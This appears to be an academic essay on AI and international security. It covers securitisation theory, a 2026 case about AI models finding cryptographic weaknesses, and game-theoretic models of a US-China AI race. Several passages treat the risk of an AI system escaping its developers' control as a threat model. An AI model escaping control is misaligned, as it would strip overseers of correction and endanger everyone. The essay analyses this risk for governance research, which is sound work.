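Common security still focuses on protecting states. In *Existential Security* (2020), international relations scholar Nathan Sears proposed making humanity the object of protection against the worst dangers, because the means of destruction had become planetary while the means of protection remained national. National security leaves out threats to the whole species, and human security covers so many harms that it gives extinction no priority. Sears drew on securitisation theory, which studies how issues come to count as security threats that justify exceptional measures. He argued that its logic stays the same whether the threat is to a state or to humanity.

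Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, doubt that the logic of national security transfers easily to the whole planet. Ideas of security developed around sovereign states, with enemies, emergencies and a ruler who decides when normal politics must stop. Somebody would still have to make that decision for the planet. Humanity has no government, so the decision is likely to fall to whoever is already powerful, and Hobson and Corry warn of "a hegemonic set of interests posing as humanity". They add that people have committed a good deal of violence in the name of humanity and civilisation.

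They also object to treating risks as threats. A threat is direct and looming, while a risk is a condition that might lead to harm someday. Emergency powers against a threat can end when the threat does, but there is always another risk to justify keeping them. Their example is philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), which makes a case for surveillance of the whole planet because someone might invent a cheap means of mass destruction.

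This is a serious objection to the entente strategy, and to any plan in which a few companies or governments control dangerous AI on everyone's behalf. It is a weaker objection to protecting humanity as such. Governments also claim to speak for nations, sometimes falsely, and few people conclude that nations should go undefended. Common security partly avoids the problem because the adversary speaks for itself and has to agree. But it gives a voice only to the adversaries. A treaty between Washington and Beijing could work well as common security and still leave Nigeria or Brazil with rules they had no part in writing.

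### What "safety" means in three sets of policy texts

Rivals who agree that they can only be safe together may still disagree about what safety means. Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, looked for such differences in official AI policy texts from the European Union, the United States and China between 2023 and 2025, including the EU's AI Act, President Biden's executive order and China's Global AI Governance Initiative.

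They passed a window of fifteen words along each set of texts and counted which terms fell inside it together. To filter out words that meet only because both are common, they used a measure called normalised pointwise mutual information:

$$\text{NPMI}(x,y)=\frac{\log_2\dfrac{P(x,y)}{P(x)\,P(y)}}{-\log_2 P(x,y)}$$

$P(x)$ is the share of windows that contain the word $x$, and $P(x,y)$ is the share that contain both $x$ and $y$. A score of 0 means the words appear together as often as expected by chance, and 1 means they always appear together. The starting word for Chinese was *anquan*, which means both "safety" and "security".

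| Texts | Word most closely tied to "safety" | NPMI | Windows with that word | Of these, windows that also contain "safety" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | health | 0.517 | 975 | 715 |
| United States | robustness | 0.383 | 15 | 14 |
| China | stability | 0.242 | 135 | 128 |

Guo and Zhang conclude that the three powers govern different things under the name "AI". In their reading, the EU treats AI as a product to certify, the United States as a system to make reliable, and China as infrastructure to keep in line with social order. The words with the strongest links to other well-linked words also support this reading. They were "conformity assessment" in the EU, "education" in the United States, and a term for AI-generated content in China. Guo and Zhang call this "structural incommensurability" and argue that coordination fails, even where governments sincerely want it, because there is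 no common object to coordinate on.

The American result, unlike the European one, rests on very little text. If the window moves one word at a time, as the counts suggest, a single use of a word falls into fifteen windows. "Robustness" has a total of fifteen, as does "reliability", which came next, so the finding that Americans understand safety as robustness may come from a single sentence. The count for "stability" in the Chinese texts corresponds to about nine uses. The scores also can't be used to rank the three powers. China's is the lowest even though "stability" hardly ever appears without *anquan* nearby, because *anquan* is so common in these texts that it would often appear near "stability" by chance.

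The choice of starting word is another problem, because an English text can use "safety" for accidents and "security" for enemies, while a Chinese text has *anquan* for both. Some of the difference that Guo and Zhang attribute to political systems may therefore come from vocabulary. The American texts are also partly out of date, since Biden's order is no longer in force.

Even a much larger word count could not show what officials do. Guo and Zhang acknowledge that policy texts record an ideal of governance, and that enforcement may differ. A window of fifteen words also does not distinguish a sentence that equates safety with stability from one that contrasts them. The claim that different vocabularies lead to failed coordination needs separate evidence, since negotiators can agree to count missiles, or to report an escaped AI system within a day, without sharing a philosophy of security.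 The study is a useful warning against reading the word "safety" in a joint communiqué as agreement, but it only weakly supports the claim that rivalry is not the main obstacle, because Washington and Beijing are plainly competing over the same chips.

### Telling a rival about weak cryptography

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said in a joint statement that their researchers, working separately and testing unreleased models, had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Cryptography protects messages, payments and software updates with mathematical problems that are supposed to be infeasible to solve without a key. The companies had promptly told the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They named no algorithms and withheld their methods. They said the findings posed no immediate threat to the public and recommended moving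 faster to post-quantum cryptography. These newer standards, designed to resist quantum computers, use different mathematics and do not share the weaknesses.

The secrecy around the December findings was a choice. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) had described two other attacks openly, since neither affected any system in use. The December findings did, and news of them spread from Washington. Martin's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels. China got the public version, which Xinhua's *美人工智能企业说将加快向后量子密码迁移* (2026) relayed in Chinese within a day. In their statement, Anthropic and OpenAI mention no private warning to any government except the American one.

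A government could share three things with a rival: a general warning with the remedy, the names of the affected algorithms, and the method of attack. Whether it should share each of them depends on whether it is pursuing national or shared security.

National security can justify contradictory policies, much as Wolfers would have expected. The NSA both breaks foreign codes and protects American ones. A codebreaker would keep the weakness secret and read Chinese traffic for as long as possible. A defender would want every American bank and power station to upgrade at once, which requires a public warning that China will also read. The US government has a formal process for deciding whether to disclose security flaws or exploit them. The security researcher Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, thinks this process favours secrecy and doubts that it covers attacks on the mathematics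 of cryptography at all. This time the defenders won, at least in public, but the reported reasoning concerned only national security. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, writes that the administration had asked the companies to pause the work, and that intelligence officials feared China might steal it.

Common security and national security support the same conclusion about the general warning. Less obviously, they also agree on the method, because both countries are safer if it stays secret. The NSA says that adversaries are collecting encrypted data now in order to decrypt it later, as Chan (2026) reports in *Tech companies back US call to upgrade encryption systems*. An upgrade protects new messages but not copies already taken. Handing over the method would therefore expose old American secrets to China and, once it leaked further, old Chinese secrets to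 everyone else.

The main difference is over who is told the names of the algorithms. A government that followed Palme would give them to Beijing privately, at about the time it told its allies, because a collapse of trust in Chinese banks would hurt the United States too, and because China would assume the worst if it suspected a hidden American advantage. The names matter more to China than to Britain because China has its own national cryptographic standards, including an elliptic-curve system called SM2, and its engineers cannot tell from the public warning whether they need to replace it. Secrecy may also protect less than it seems to, since Chinese cryptographers can read the NSA's guidance. Soghoian reports that the cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda studied which algorithms that guidance singles out and inferred that the discovery may be an attack on widely used 256-bit elliptic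 curves.

Beijing might suspect that a private warning was a trick to push Chinese companies towards standards that the NSA knows how to break. If the attack were practical, the Americans could prove it without revealing how it works. Chinese experts would generate a new public key, and the Americans would send back the matching private key. But VandeHei reports that the companies have not cracked encryption and only think they plausibly could with enough computing power, so a demonstration might cost a great deal or fail. A mutual promise not to exploit the weakness would also be worth little, because reading intercepted messages leaves no trace. Common security would therefore depend mainly on both sides repairing their systems, and very little on restraint.

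Under cooperative security, governments would agree in advance that all participants receive the same notice at the same time. The two governments agreed in September to set up a channel for AI incidents, which could carry such notices. Collective security would apply only after someone used the weakness to attack. A government invoking indivisible security would argue that the other side gains at its expense by keeping the secret, and would demand full disclosure, including the method. The same principle would require it to share whatever its own codebreakers had found.

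Human security is a reason to tell software maintainers in every country which algorithms to replace, and not to tip off Beijing privately. Chen's ministry treats political speech as a security threat and might use an early hint against Chinese dissidents whose old messages it has stored. The same worry applies to Washington, or to any other state that learns of a weakness before its citizens do.

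Existential security hardly applies to the flaw itself, because weak encryption would not end humanity. Its followers would worry more about models that can find such flaws, and would want to keep the methods away from every state. According to The Jerusalem Post's *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, the agency is instead considering security clearances for sensitive cryptography research and limits on what commercial AI users can do in the field. Such rules might protect people everywhere, but they would also let one country's intelligence service decide who may study the mathematics that everybody's privacy depends on, which is very close to what Hobson and Corry feared. Jay Clayton, the US director of national intelligence, asked the companies to act in the interest of "the American people and the world", as Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026) report in *The world is not ending*.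 He then called the safety, security and prosperity of the American people the administration's "North Star".

For most of the notions, the dispute is only about the names of the algorithms, which is narrower than either government's rhetoric suggests. This case is easy, however, because each country can install a remedy by itself without letting anyone inspect its laboratories. No such remedy exists for a model that has escaped its developer's control. In that case, a government that told its rival too little could not count on the rival's engineers to fix the problem on their own.

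## What happens when an issue is declared a security matter

Wolfers complained about how freely people use the label "national security". Securitisation theory is about what happens once others accept that label. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out the theory in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). They belong to the Copenhagen School, which is named after the Copenhagen Peace Research Institute (Critical Legal Thinking, *Key Concept*, 2025).

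### From a claim to an emergency

Securitisation begins when somebody with authority, the "securitising actor", declares that something threatens the survival of a "referent object", such as a state, and that normal politics cannot save it. This declaration is only a "securitising move" until an audience accepts it. The audience is whoever the actor needs to convince, such as a parliament or the voters. If they agree, the actor can take exceptional measures that would normally cause an outcry, such as keeping research secret, skipping legislative debate or spying on citizens.

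Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde compared declaring a threat to making a promise or naming a ship, where "by saying the words, something is done", a line quoted in E-International Relations' *Securitisation Theory*. The danger may be real, but its size does not determine whether people treat it as a security matter. In an example from Futerman's *Against Aschenbrenner* (2024), country A builds a coal plant near its border, and the smoke kills ten of country B's citizens every year. Nobody would expect B to bomb the plant, but if A fired a missile that killed five people, an attack on the launch site would seem a real possibility.

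The Copenhagen School saw security as a failure to deal with a problem through normal politics, according to E-International Relations. It did not recommend securitising issues. Hobson and Corry recount that Wæver was criticising scholars who wanted to treat poverty or the environment as security matters. His objection was that they had not considered how the security label, which tends to divide people into "us and them", would change the politics of those fields.

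### A Manhattan Project for AI

In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme to speed up development of artificial general intelligence (AGI). It modelled the programme on the Manhattan Project, the secret wartime effort that built the atomic bomb. *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, 2025) mentions the proposal as an example of how far security concerns might push a government.

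In the theory's terms, the commission is the securitising actor, the United States is the referent object, and the threat is that China develops AGI first. Congress is the main audience because it would have to pay. If Congress agreed, the government could classify the research and decide who may work on it. Classification would also help keep the audience convinced, since it lets security agencies control what outsiders learn about the threat, as *High vs. Low AGI* (2025) points out.

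Secrecy of this kind would make governance harder even without a rival. Leicht argues in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy of AI Securitisation* that a government can dismiss outside experts by saying they don't know what the secret systems can do. It can also take decisions about acceptable risk out of public debate. Leicht thinks the change is irreversible because companies come to depend on defence contracts and the Pentagon keeps its new budget.

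In the United States, the audience has only partly accepted AI as a security matter. Writing in 2025, Leicht saw few signs that Washington was taking over AI. When President Trump presented Stargate, a $500 billion private investment in computing for OpenAI, he talked almost entirely about civilian uses and risks. Private investors were already funding progress, and Trump's allies in the technology industry wanted the government to keep out. Companies still build America's frontier models, but in June 2026 the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models without first persuading Congress or the public that there was an emergency. Leicht treats securitisation as a spectrum, with the Manhattan Project at one end and consumer electronics near the other. That fits the American record better than the idea that an audience accepts a security claim at a single moment.

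The same audience may also accept emergency measures more readily for some kinds of AI than for others. *High vs. Low AGI* predicts that people will resist such measures more for chatbots, which they use themselves, than for AGI, because they have no experience of AGI to weigh against a frightening description of it.

### Threats, risks and ordinary politics

People can warn that an issue threatens security without calling for emergency powers. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells distinguish two kinds of securitisation from ordinary politics, adapting a scheme that Rhinard and colleagues developed for climate policy. The last column of the table below applies the scheme to an AI model that could help someone make a dangerous virus.

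| Logic | What the speaker describes | What it justifies | Applied to the virus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat-based securitisation | Direct harm to something people value, usually from an enemy | Exceptional measures, including secrecy | A rival is preparing an attack, so the state takes control of the model |
| Risk-based securitisation | Conditions that could lead to harm | Precautions and safety margins | Developers must test models, and DNA suppliers must screen orders |
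| Ordinary politics | A problem to weigh against other goods | Compromise | Legislators decide how much medical research to give up for safety |

Rivals should find the risk logic easier to share, since neither has to accept the role of the enemy. Its drawback, as Hobson and Corry pointed out, is that precautions have no natural end. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells still prefer it to the threat logic, and hope governments will eventually handle AI through ordinary politics.

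They wanted to know which logic American institutions use. They gathered 25 "speech acts" from government bodies, technical and scientific organisations and individual experts, and the press (CNN and The New York Times), tagged passages with thirty codes, and counted each code. "Security" appeared most often, 1,367 times, followed by "risk" with 1,135. "Threat" appeared 383 times and "adversary" 255. The high count for "security" means little, because they had chosen government documents that discussed AI in connection with national security, technological risks or emerging threats. The pairs of codes that occurred together are more informative.

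| Code | Together with "risk" | Together with "threat" | Together with "adversary" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security | 145 | 90 | 25 |
| Control | 106 | 14 | 13 |
| Regulation | 66 | 7 | 1 |
| Militarisation | 27 | 11 | 18 |
| Protection | 27 | 20 | 5 |

The code "regulation" occurred with "risk" more than nine times as often as with "threat", although "risk" was only about three times as common overall. "Regulation" occurred with "adversary" only once, while "militarisation" did so 18 times. Passages about rules were therefore mostly separate from passages about enemies.

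The threat texts and the risk texts also often came from different institutions. In President Biden's 2023 executive order, "regulation" made up 20.32 per cent of all codings and "militarisation" 1.60 per cent. In the 2019 report of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which referred to China 696 times, "regulation" made up 3.34 per cent and "militarisation" 10.67 per cent. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells conclude that defence and security bodies tend towards the threat logic and civilian departments towards the risk logic. Most of the threat texts dated from Trump's first term and most of the risk texts from Biden's, but they had too few documents to separate the effect of the president from that of the institution. Two texts, including a State Department statement from 2024, contained no securitising language.

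The split between institutions is believable, but it partly reflects what each institution was set up to do. A commission with "national security" in its name will write about adversaries whatever its members think of AI.

Scientists and technical organisations mostly named humanity as the thing in danger, which is called macrosecuritisation, or securitisation above the level of the state. The International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists, issued statements in Oxford, Beijing and Venice. These warned of catastrophe but asked for research and international governance, so Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells class them as risk-based. The Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement of 2023 put extinction from AI beside pandemics and nuclear war, and they class it as threat-based. Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* was an exception to the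 focus on humanity, since it centred on the United States and its rivalry with China. The finding about scientists is weaker than the one about government, because three of the texts come from a single forum that exists to bring rival countries' scientists together.

### Why appeals to humanity fail

Buzan and Wæver argued in 2009 that states and civilisations last better than humanity as objects of protection, because each has a clear opponent to define itself against. Nathan Sears, who had proposed making humanity the object of security policy, developed this argument into a theory in his doctoral dissertation, *Great Power Rivalry and Macrosecuritization Failure* (2023).

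Sears asked why states so rarely take extraordinary action against threats to all of humanity. He defined macrosecuritisation failure as a case in which someone with a reasonable claim to speak on an issue warns of an existential threat to humanity and proposes a way to survive it, but states do too little to reduce or neutralise the threat. No world government can decide for humanity, so the outcome depends on whether the great powers agree.

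According to Sears, leaders hear two competing narratives, one in which the technology endangers everyone and the remedy is restraint by all, and another in which the rival is the danger and the remedy is to stay ahead of it. He named three variables that decide which prevails.

1. The stability of the distribution of power between states. If it is shifting, each great power has more reason to fear falling behind.
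2. The power and interests of the domestic actors who compete to persuade the state. Scientists may want restraint while armed forces and companies want a programme.
3. Political leaders' own beliefs about which threat is worse.

When these conditions favour the national narrative, fear of the other state outweighs fear of the shared danger, and macrosecuritisation fails. Sears studied the 1940s attempt to put atomic energy under international control, the Biological Weapons Convention, and AI since 2014.

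For AI in late 2026, the variables mostly point to failure. Chinese models have nearly caught up with American ones in general performance, so the distribution of power is unsettled. AI companies and security agencies have much to gain from describing AI development as a race. Trump publicly dismisses the catastrophic scenarios, though Xi Jinping speaks of keeping AI under human control. The theory therefore predicts that Washington and Beijing may agree on small measures but not on limits strict enough to remove the danger. The incident channel they agreed on in September 2026 fits that prediction, because reporting accidents does not limit what anyone can build.

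An agreement between the two governments on binding limits to frontier training, with inspections, would count against the theory if each still treated the other as a greater danger than AI. If relations improved and leaders came to fear AI itself but still agreed on nothing, that would also be hard to reconcile with the theory. Rivalry would then not be the main obstacle, and commercial pressure would be the most obvious alternative explanation.

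Such tests are fair only if researchers measure the narratives before they know the outcome. A historian who knows that negotiations failed can always find speeches about the national interest to blame. Researchers could avoid this by coding leaders' speeches now, much as Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells coded their documents, and comparing the results with what governments do later.

### The case against "Situational Awareness"

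In 2024, Futerman used Sears's theory to criticize Aschenbrenner's essay. By Futerman's count, the essay mentions "national security" 31 times and "humanity" six times. Of its seven uses of "existential", only one clearly refers to AI's danger to humanity, while three refer to an "existential race" with China. Futerman mainly objects that the essay helps bring about the race it forecasts. Aschenbrenner dismisses a pause because there is a race, then supports racing because a pause is not an option.

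Futerman also doubts that a country would ever use the safety margin Aschenbrenner wants it to gain, and adds that leaders may keep racing when nobody is close behind. The United States, for example, kept building the atomic bomb after the German project had failed.

The word counts prove little by themselves, since an author can worry about losing control of AI without writing "humanity", as Aschenbrenner does. The argument about the margin is much stronger. Another of Futerman's arguments is weaker now that American companies have raised enough money privately to run a very expensive AI race without anybody declaring an emergency. Futerman reasoned that AGI might cost so much that only a government project could pay for it, so without national securitisation it would arrive much later and a pause would be easier.

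### Securitisation in China

Beijing does not need a legislature's permission to take exceptional measures, so the audience there has a different role. Zeng (2021) argues in *Securitization of Artificial Intelligence in China* that the central government presents AI as a security matter to mobilise local governments, companies, intellectuals and the public. Old anxieties about technological backwardness and the leadership's concern for the regime's survival make the message persuasive. But Zeng warns that it could turn China's AI industry inward and damage the country's ambition to lead.

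*ChatGPT as a security threat* (Zeng, 2025) describes how ChatGPT's appearance made Chinese leaders worry about both losing ground to the United States and losing ideological control at home. They responded with rules for generative AI, so security fears produced regulation as well as competition, although the regulation was meant to preserve domestic stability. In a 2022 book, reviewed by Forsyth in *Book Review*, Zeng argues that economic priorities drive China's AI policies more than security does. If so, some of Beijing's security language is meant to get officials and firms to work harder, and American readers who take all of it as evidence of a race for military supremacy will overestimate the threat.

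### Whether the label causes anything

Securitisation theory describes how people talk about danger better than it explains what governments do. A government may decide on a policy for commercial reasons and add the security language afterwards. Agencies can also treat something as a threat through routine surveillance or licensing, without any dramatic speech. The theory's own specialists disagree about what kind of theory it is, if it is one at all, and Wæver took part in a published debate on the question, *What kind of theory* (Guzzini, Balzacq and colleagues, 2015).

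Even a successful appeal may not have the intended effect. According to Farrand's *Promising security, delivering dependency*, the European Union persuaded its audience that access to semiconductors was an existential matter. But declaring the matter urgent does not shorten the many years it takes to build the capacity to make chips.

Sears's evidence is also thin. The dissertation has three main case studies. Futerman takes a longer list of ten issues from it, but they overlap, since four concern nuclear weapons and two concern the climate. Scholars also disagree about which attempts failed. Futerman counts nuclear non-proliferation and the nuclear winter campaign as at least partial successes, whereas Uchaev and Kvartalnov (2024), in *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*, hold that no attempt concerning nuclear weapons or the climate has yet succeeded. They offer another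 explanation for failure, that policymakers tend to "eternalize" global threats, or treat them as a permanent condition of life.

Uncertainty may matter as much as rivalry. *My new article on how x-risky technology gets locked in*, a summary of a 2026 journal article that builds on Sears, points out that when scientists invented the atomic bomb, people disagreed about whether it endangered humanity. By the time most of them recognised the danger, states had organised their defences around the weapon. The same could happen with AI, even between countries on good terms, because experts still dispute how dangerous it is while businesses and armies are coming to rely on it.

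The practical objection is that a security label can help safety. Leicht, though wary of securitisation, acknowledges that Republicans in the United States were reluctant to regulate a commercial product but might well want a strategic capability to be safe and reliable. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells add that precautions a country takes for its own sake can protect others. If the United States makes AI developers protect their models' weights from China, the weights will also be harder for terrorists to steal. If it limits the information about biology that models can provide, it lowers the risk of an epidemic everywhere. Governments that begin with such precautions may later cooperate on problems they cannot handle alone.

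By contrast, *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that once policymakers equate AI leadership with national security, choices with several reasonable answers turn into "binary questions of national survival", and the case against regulation becomes almost irresistible. Both effects are plausible, and which one dominates depends largely on what officials fear. Officials who fear that an AI system will escape or help to make a weapon have a national security reason to require safeguards, while those who mainly fear that China will get ahead see the same safeguards as a delay.

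This weakens Sears's contrast between the nation and humanity, because a government acting only in its own interest can still protect humanity if it fears the right threat. Many safety rules can be made without declaring AI a security matter. Biden's order required developers of the largest models to report on their training and test results, and Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells note that such duties are standard in the pharmaceutical and aviation industries. They think a government would probably need securitisation only for much more drastic measures, such as registering, monitoring and controlling every AI system above a certain level of capability.

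## Whether competition over AI rules out cooperation

Sears's theory predicts that great powers will usually fear each other more than the dangers they share. This fear makes cooperation hard, but not necessarily irrational. A government that distrusts its rival completely may still do better by holding back, as long as the rival holds back too. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can show when this is true.

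### What kind of race it is

In an arms race, rivals build up weapons in response to each other. Military drones and hacking tools fit this description, but AI as a whole does not. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that look to nuclear history for lessons about AI, and found that scholars tended to reject the "arms race" label because AI has uses across the whole economy. Falling behind a rival in hospital software, for example, does not put a country at risk of losing a war the way falling behind in missiles can.

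An innovation race is a contest to make a discovery first, as when drug companies compete for a patent. Frontier AI fits this description if the first superintelligence gives its owner a lasting lead, as Aschenbrenner expects. If rivals can copy each breakthrough within months, coming first matters much less. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) notes that some analysts expect espionage to make any advantage short-lived.

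A security dilemma arises when one state's defences alarm others into arming, which can happen even when neither side wants to beat the other. The political scientist John Herz coined the term in 1950. Robert Jervis argued in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978) that the problem is worst when attack is easier than defence and outsiders cannot tell which one a state is preparing for.

Attack and defence are very hard to tell apart with AI, because the same skill at finding software flaws serves both. Rendall and colleagues add that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles, and that tests of its abilities are imprecise. Two countries might therefore enter a crisis each believing it would win. It is less clear whether AI favours attack. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that attackers have a strong advantage in biological terrorism and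 in hacking critical infrastructure. But the political scientist James Fearon, whom Rendall and colleagues cite, thinks countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even from a superintelligence.

American chip controls can contribute to a security dilemma. Washington presents them as protection against Chinese weapons, but Beijing sees an attempt to hold China back, which gives it more reason to build its own chips. Reassurance can help when both sides only want to be safe, but it does little against a state that wants to dominate. America's 2025 AI plan, which aims for "global dominance", gives Beijing grounds to think the United States is such a state.

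### A worked example

Suppose two states each decide, without knowing the other's choice, whether to race for a very powerful AI or show restraint. Winning is worth 12 and losing 0. If both show restraint, each gets 5 from slower and safer progress. If there is a disaster, neither state wins and each gets −20. If both race, a disaster happens with probability $d$, and otherwise each has an even chance of winning. A state that races alone wins unless there is a disaster.

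If only one state races, the danger might be half what it is when two race, because a state without a competitor has time to be careful. Or the danger might be the same, because one uncontrolled AI is enough for a disaster. The table gives a state's expected payoff in each case, the average of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities.

| What happens | Lone racer half as dangerous | Lone racer equally dangerous |
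|---|---|---|
| Both show restraint | $5$ | $5$ |
| This state races alone | $12(1-d/2)-20(d/2)=12-16d$ | $12(1-d)-20d=12-32d$ |
| Only the rival races | $-20(d/2)=-10d$ | $-20d$ |
| Both race | $6(1-d)-20d=6-26d$ | $6-26d$ |

Start with the half-as-dangerous case and a $d$ of 0.2. If the rival shows restraint, a state gets 8.8 by racing and 5 by showing restraint. If the rival races, it gets 0.8 by racing and −2 by showing restraint. Racing is better either way, so both race and get 0.8 each, although both could have had 5. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does best by defecting whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither defected. It requires three things:

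- Both states prefer mutual restraint to a mutual race: $5>6-26d$, so $d>1/26$, or about 0.04.
- Racing pays if the rival shows restraint: $12-16d>5$, so $d<7/16$, or about 0.44.
- Racing pays if the rival races: $6-26d>-10d$, so $d<6/16$, or 0.375.

When the risk of disaster is below 0.04, there is no dilemma. An even chance of winning 12 is worth 6, which is more than the 5 from restraint, and the risk is too small to cancel the difference.

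When $d$ is between 0.375 and about 0.44, the game is chicken, named after the contest in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. At a $d$ of 0.4, a state gets 5.6 by racing alone, more than the 5 it gets from mutual restraint. But if its rival races, it gets −4.4 by racing and −4 by giving way. Each state therefore wants to convince the other that it will never give way, and if both are convinced too late, both race and get −4.4. Above 0.44, restraint is best whatever the rival does, so no treaty is needed.

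If a lone racer is as dangerous as two, the game changes at a much lower $d$. Racing alone is worse than mutual restraint once $12-32d<5$, or when $d$ is above $7/32$ (about 0.22). The game is then a stag hunt, named after a story in which hunters who stay together catch a stag, but a hunter who expects the others to leave does better to chase a hare alone. At a $d$ of 0.3, each state gets 5 from mutual restraint, 2.4 from racing alone, −1.8 from a mutual race, and −6 from showing restraint while the rival races. Each state does best by doing what it expects the other to do. Mutual restraint and a mutual race are therefore both Nash equilibria, meaning that neither state can gain by changing its choice alone.

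The outcome of a stag hunt depends on trust. Let $q$ be the probability that the rival will show restraint. At a $d$ of 0.3, restraint is worth $5q-6(1-q)$ and racing is worth $2.4q-1.8(1-q)$, so restraint is better if $q$ is above about 0.62. That threshold is 0.82 at a $d$ of 0.25 and 0.25 at a $d$ of 0.5. The more dangerous the race, the less a state needs to trust its rival for restraint to be the better choice. Verification can supply some of that trust, and in a stag hunt it need not be perfect.

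In a prisoner's dilemma, trust alone does not produce cooperation, because a state that is certain its rival will hold back gets its best outcome by racing. An agreement therefore needs penalties for cheating. Calling the AI race a prisoner's dilemma assumes something about how dangerous a lone racer would be. At a $d$ of 0.3, the game is a prisoner's dilemma if a lone racer is half as dangerous as two racers, and a stag hunt if it is equally dangerous.

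A country that knew its rival had stopped could slow down and take care. If it wasn't sure, it would hurry as though the rival were close behind, and would probably be nearly as dangerous as a country in a real race. The stag hunt therefore seems the better assumption when countries know little about each other. Inspections could then have an awkward side effect, since a country that knew its rival had stopped could cheat at a slower, safer pace.

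The size of the disaster also matters. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 forum post, assumes that a lone racer is as dangerous as two and that mutual restraint preserves the status quo, which it values at zero. If disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, the game becomes a stag hunt when the chance of disaster reaches ten per cent. If it is 99 times as bad, the threshold is one per cent. A reader objected in the comments that leaders may judge differently, because those who hope superintelligence will save them from ageing and death have a personal reason to gamble. This is a fair objection to any model that treats a state as one person.

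### What the published models assume

In the best-known model of an AI race, from the report *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal article 2016), several teams try to build the first powerful AI, and none has the option to stop. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and $\mu$, and chooses a safety level $s$ between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI then works with probability $s$ and causes a disaster otherwise. "Enmity", $e$, measures how much a team minds losing. At $e = 0$ a team doesn't care who wins, and at $e = 1$ it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

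When none of the $n$ teams knows anyone's capability, including its own, each chooses a safety level of $\mu/(en)$, or 1 if that is smaller. With two teams, $e = 1$ (full enmity) and $\mu = 1$, safety is one half and the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. With five teams, the chance rises to 80 per cent. Halving the enmity between two teams removes the risk. Real diplomacy would not work so neatly, but the result suggests that rivals could cooperate without stopping the race by making losing less harmful, for example by promising to share the benefits.

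In the model, the chance of disaster rises from 50 to 67 per cent if the two fully hostile teams learn their own capabilities, or both teams' capabilities. Teams that know they are weak or closely matched have more reason to skimp on safety. Armstrong and colleagues modelled knowledge of capability, whereas a treaty requires knowledge of compliance. The result may still count against inspections, because an inspector checking compliance may also learn about capability. A larger limitation is that every team in the model must build AI, so the model can show how a race erodes safety but not whether an agreement to stop would last.

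Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report from the RAND research organisation, gave two countries a choice between normal and accelerated development. Accelerating improves a country's chance of being first, but puts a cost $c$ on both. Let $A$ be the value of coming first, $B$ the value of coming second, and $x$ the chance that a cautious country beats an accelerating one. Cooperation can be stable when

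$$c>(0.5-x)(A-B)$$

If first place is worth 12 more than second and the cautious country has a ten per cent chance of coming first, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma when $c$ is below 4.8. When $c$ is above 4.8, they are in what Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game, which has the same structure as the stag hunt. Abraham and colleagues assume that one accelerating country does as much damage as two, an assumption that determined the result of the worked example. They acknowledge that the game would change if two did more damage.

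In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept two assumptions that people who want to race to superintelligence usually make: it would bring a decisive military advantage, and governments are rational, well informed and concerned above all with survival. From these assumptions they conclude that governments should prefer that nobody race, for three reasons. A race could provoke a rival to attack before it loses. An AI strong enough to defeat a superpower's army would also be a mortal danger to its own country if it escaped control. Even an AI that obeyed would give a few people enough power to end democracy at home.

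Katzke and Futerman illustrate this with a stag hunt, which they call a trust dilemma. Mutual restraint is worth 10, racing alone 2, a mutual race 1, and showing restraint alone 0. With these numbers, a state should show restraint if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too. But the conclusion is built into the numbers, because they make a lone victory worth much less than mutual restraint. They also give an example that favours racing. Suppose the United States sees a ten per cent chance of losing control of its own superintelligence, and a twenty per cent chance that China will build one if the United States does not. If the United States thinks a Chinese superintelligence would be just as bad as losing control of its own, it will build one. To change that decision, an agreement would have to bring the chance of a Chinese project below ten per cent.

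Katzke and Futerman think this is feasible because a superintelligence project would look different from most civilian AI work. That is doubtful as long as companies pursue superintelligence by improving the general-purpose models they already sell. They accept that control would become harder if developers needed less computing power or could spread training over many sites.

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that fear of disaster has no effect once a race is under way. This holds in the worked example if a lone racer is as dangerous as two. Against a rival that will certainly race, a state gets $6(1-d)-20d$ by racing and $-20d$ by holding back, where $d$ is the probability of disaster. The expected loss from disaster is the same in both cases, so racing would still be better if the loss were 2,000 instead of 20. Tan concludes that "warning shots",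 meaning disasters short of extinction, will not stop the race. He proposes making developers liable for harm and making winners share the prize.

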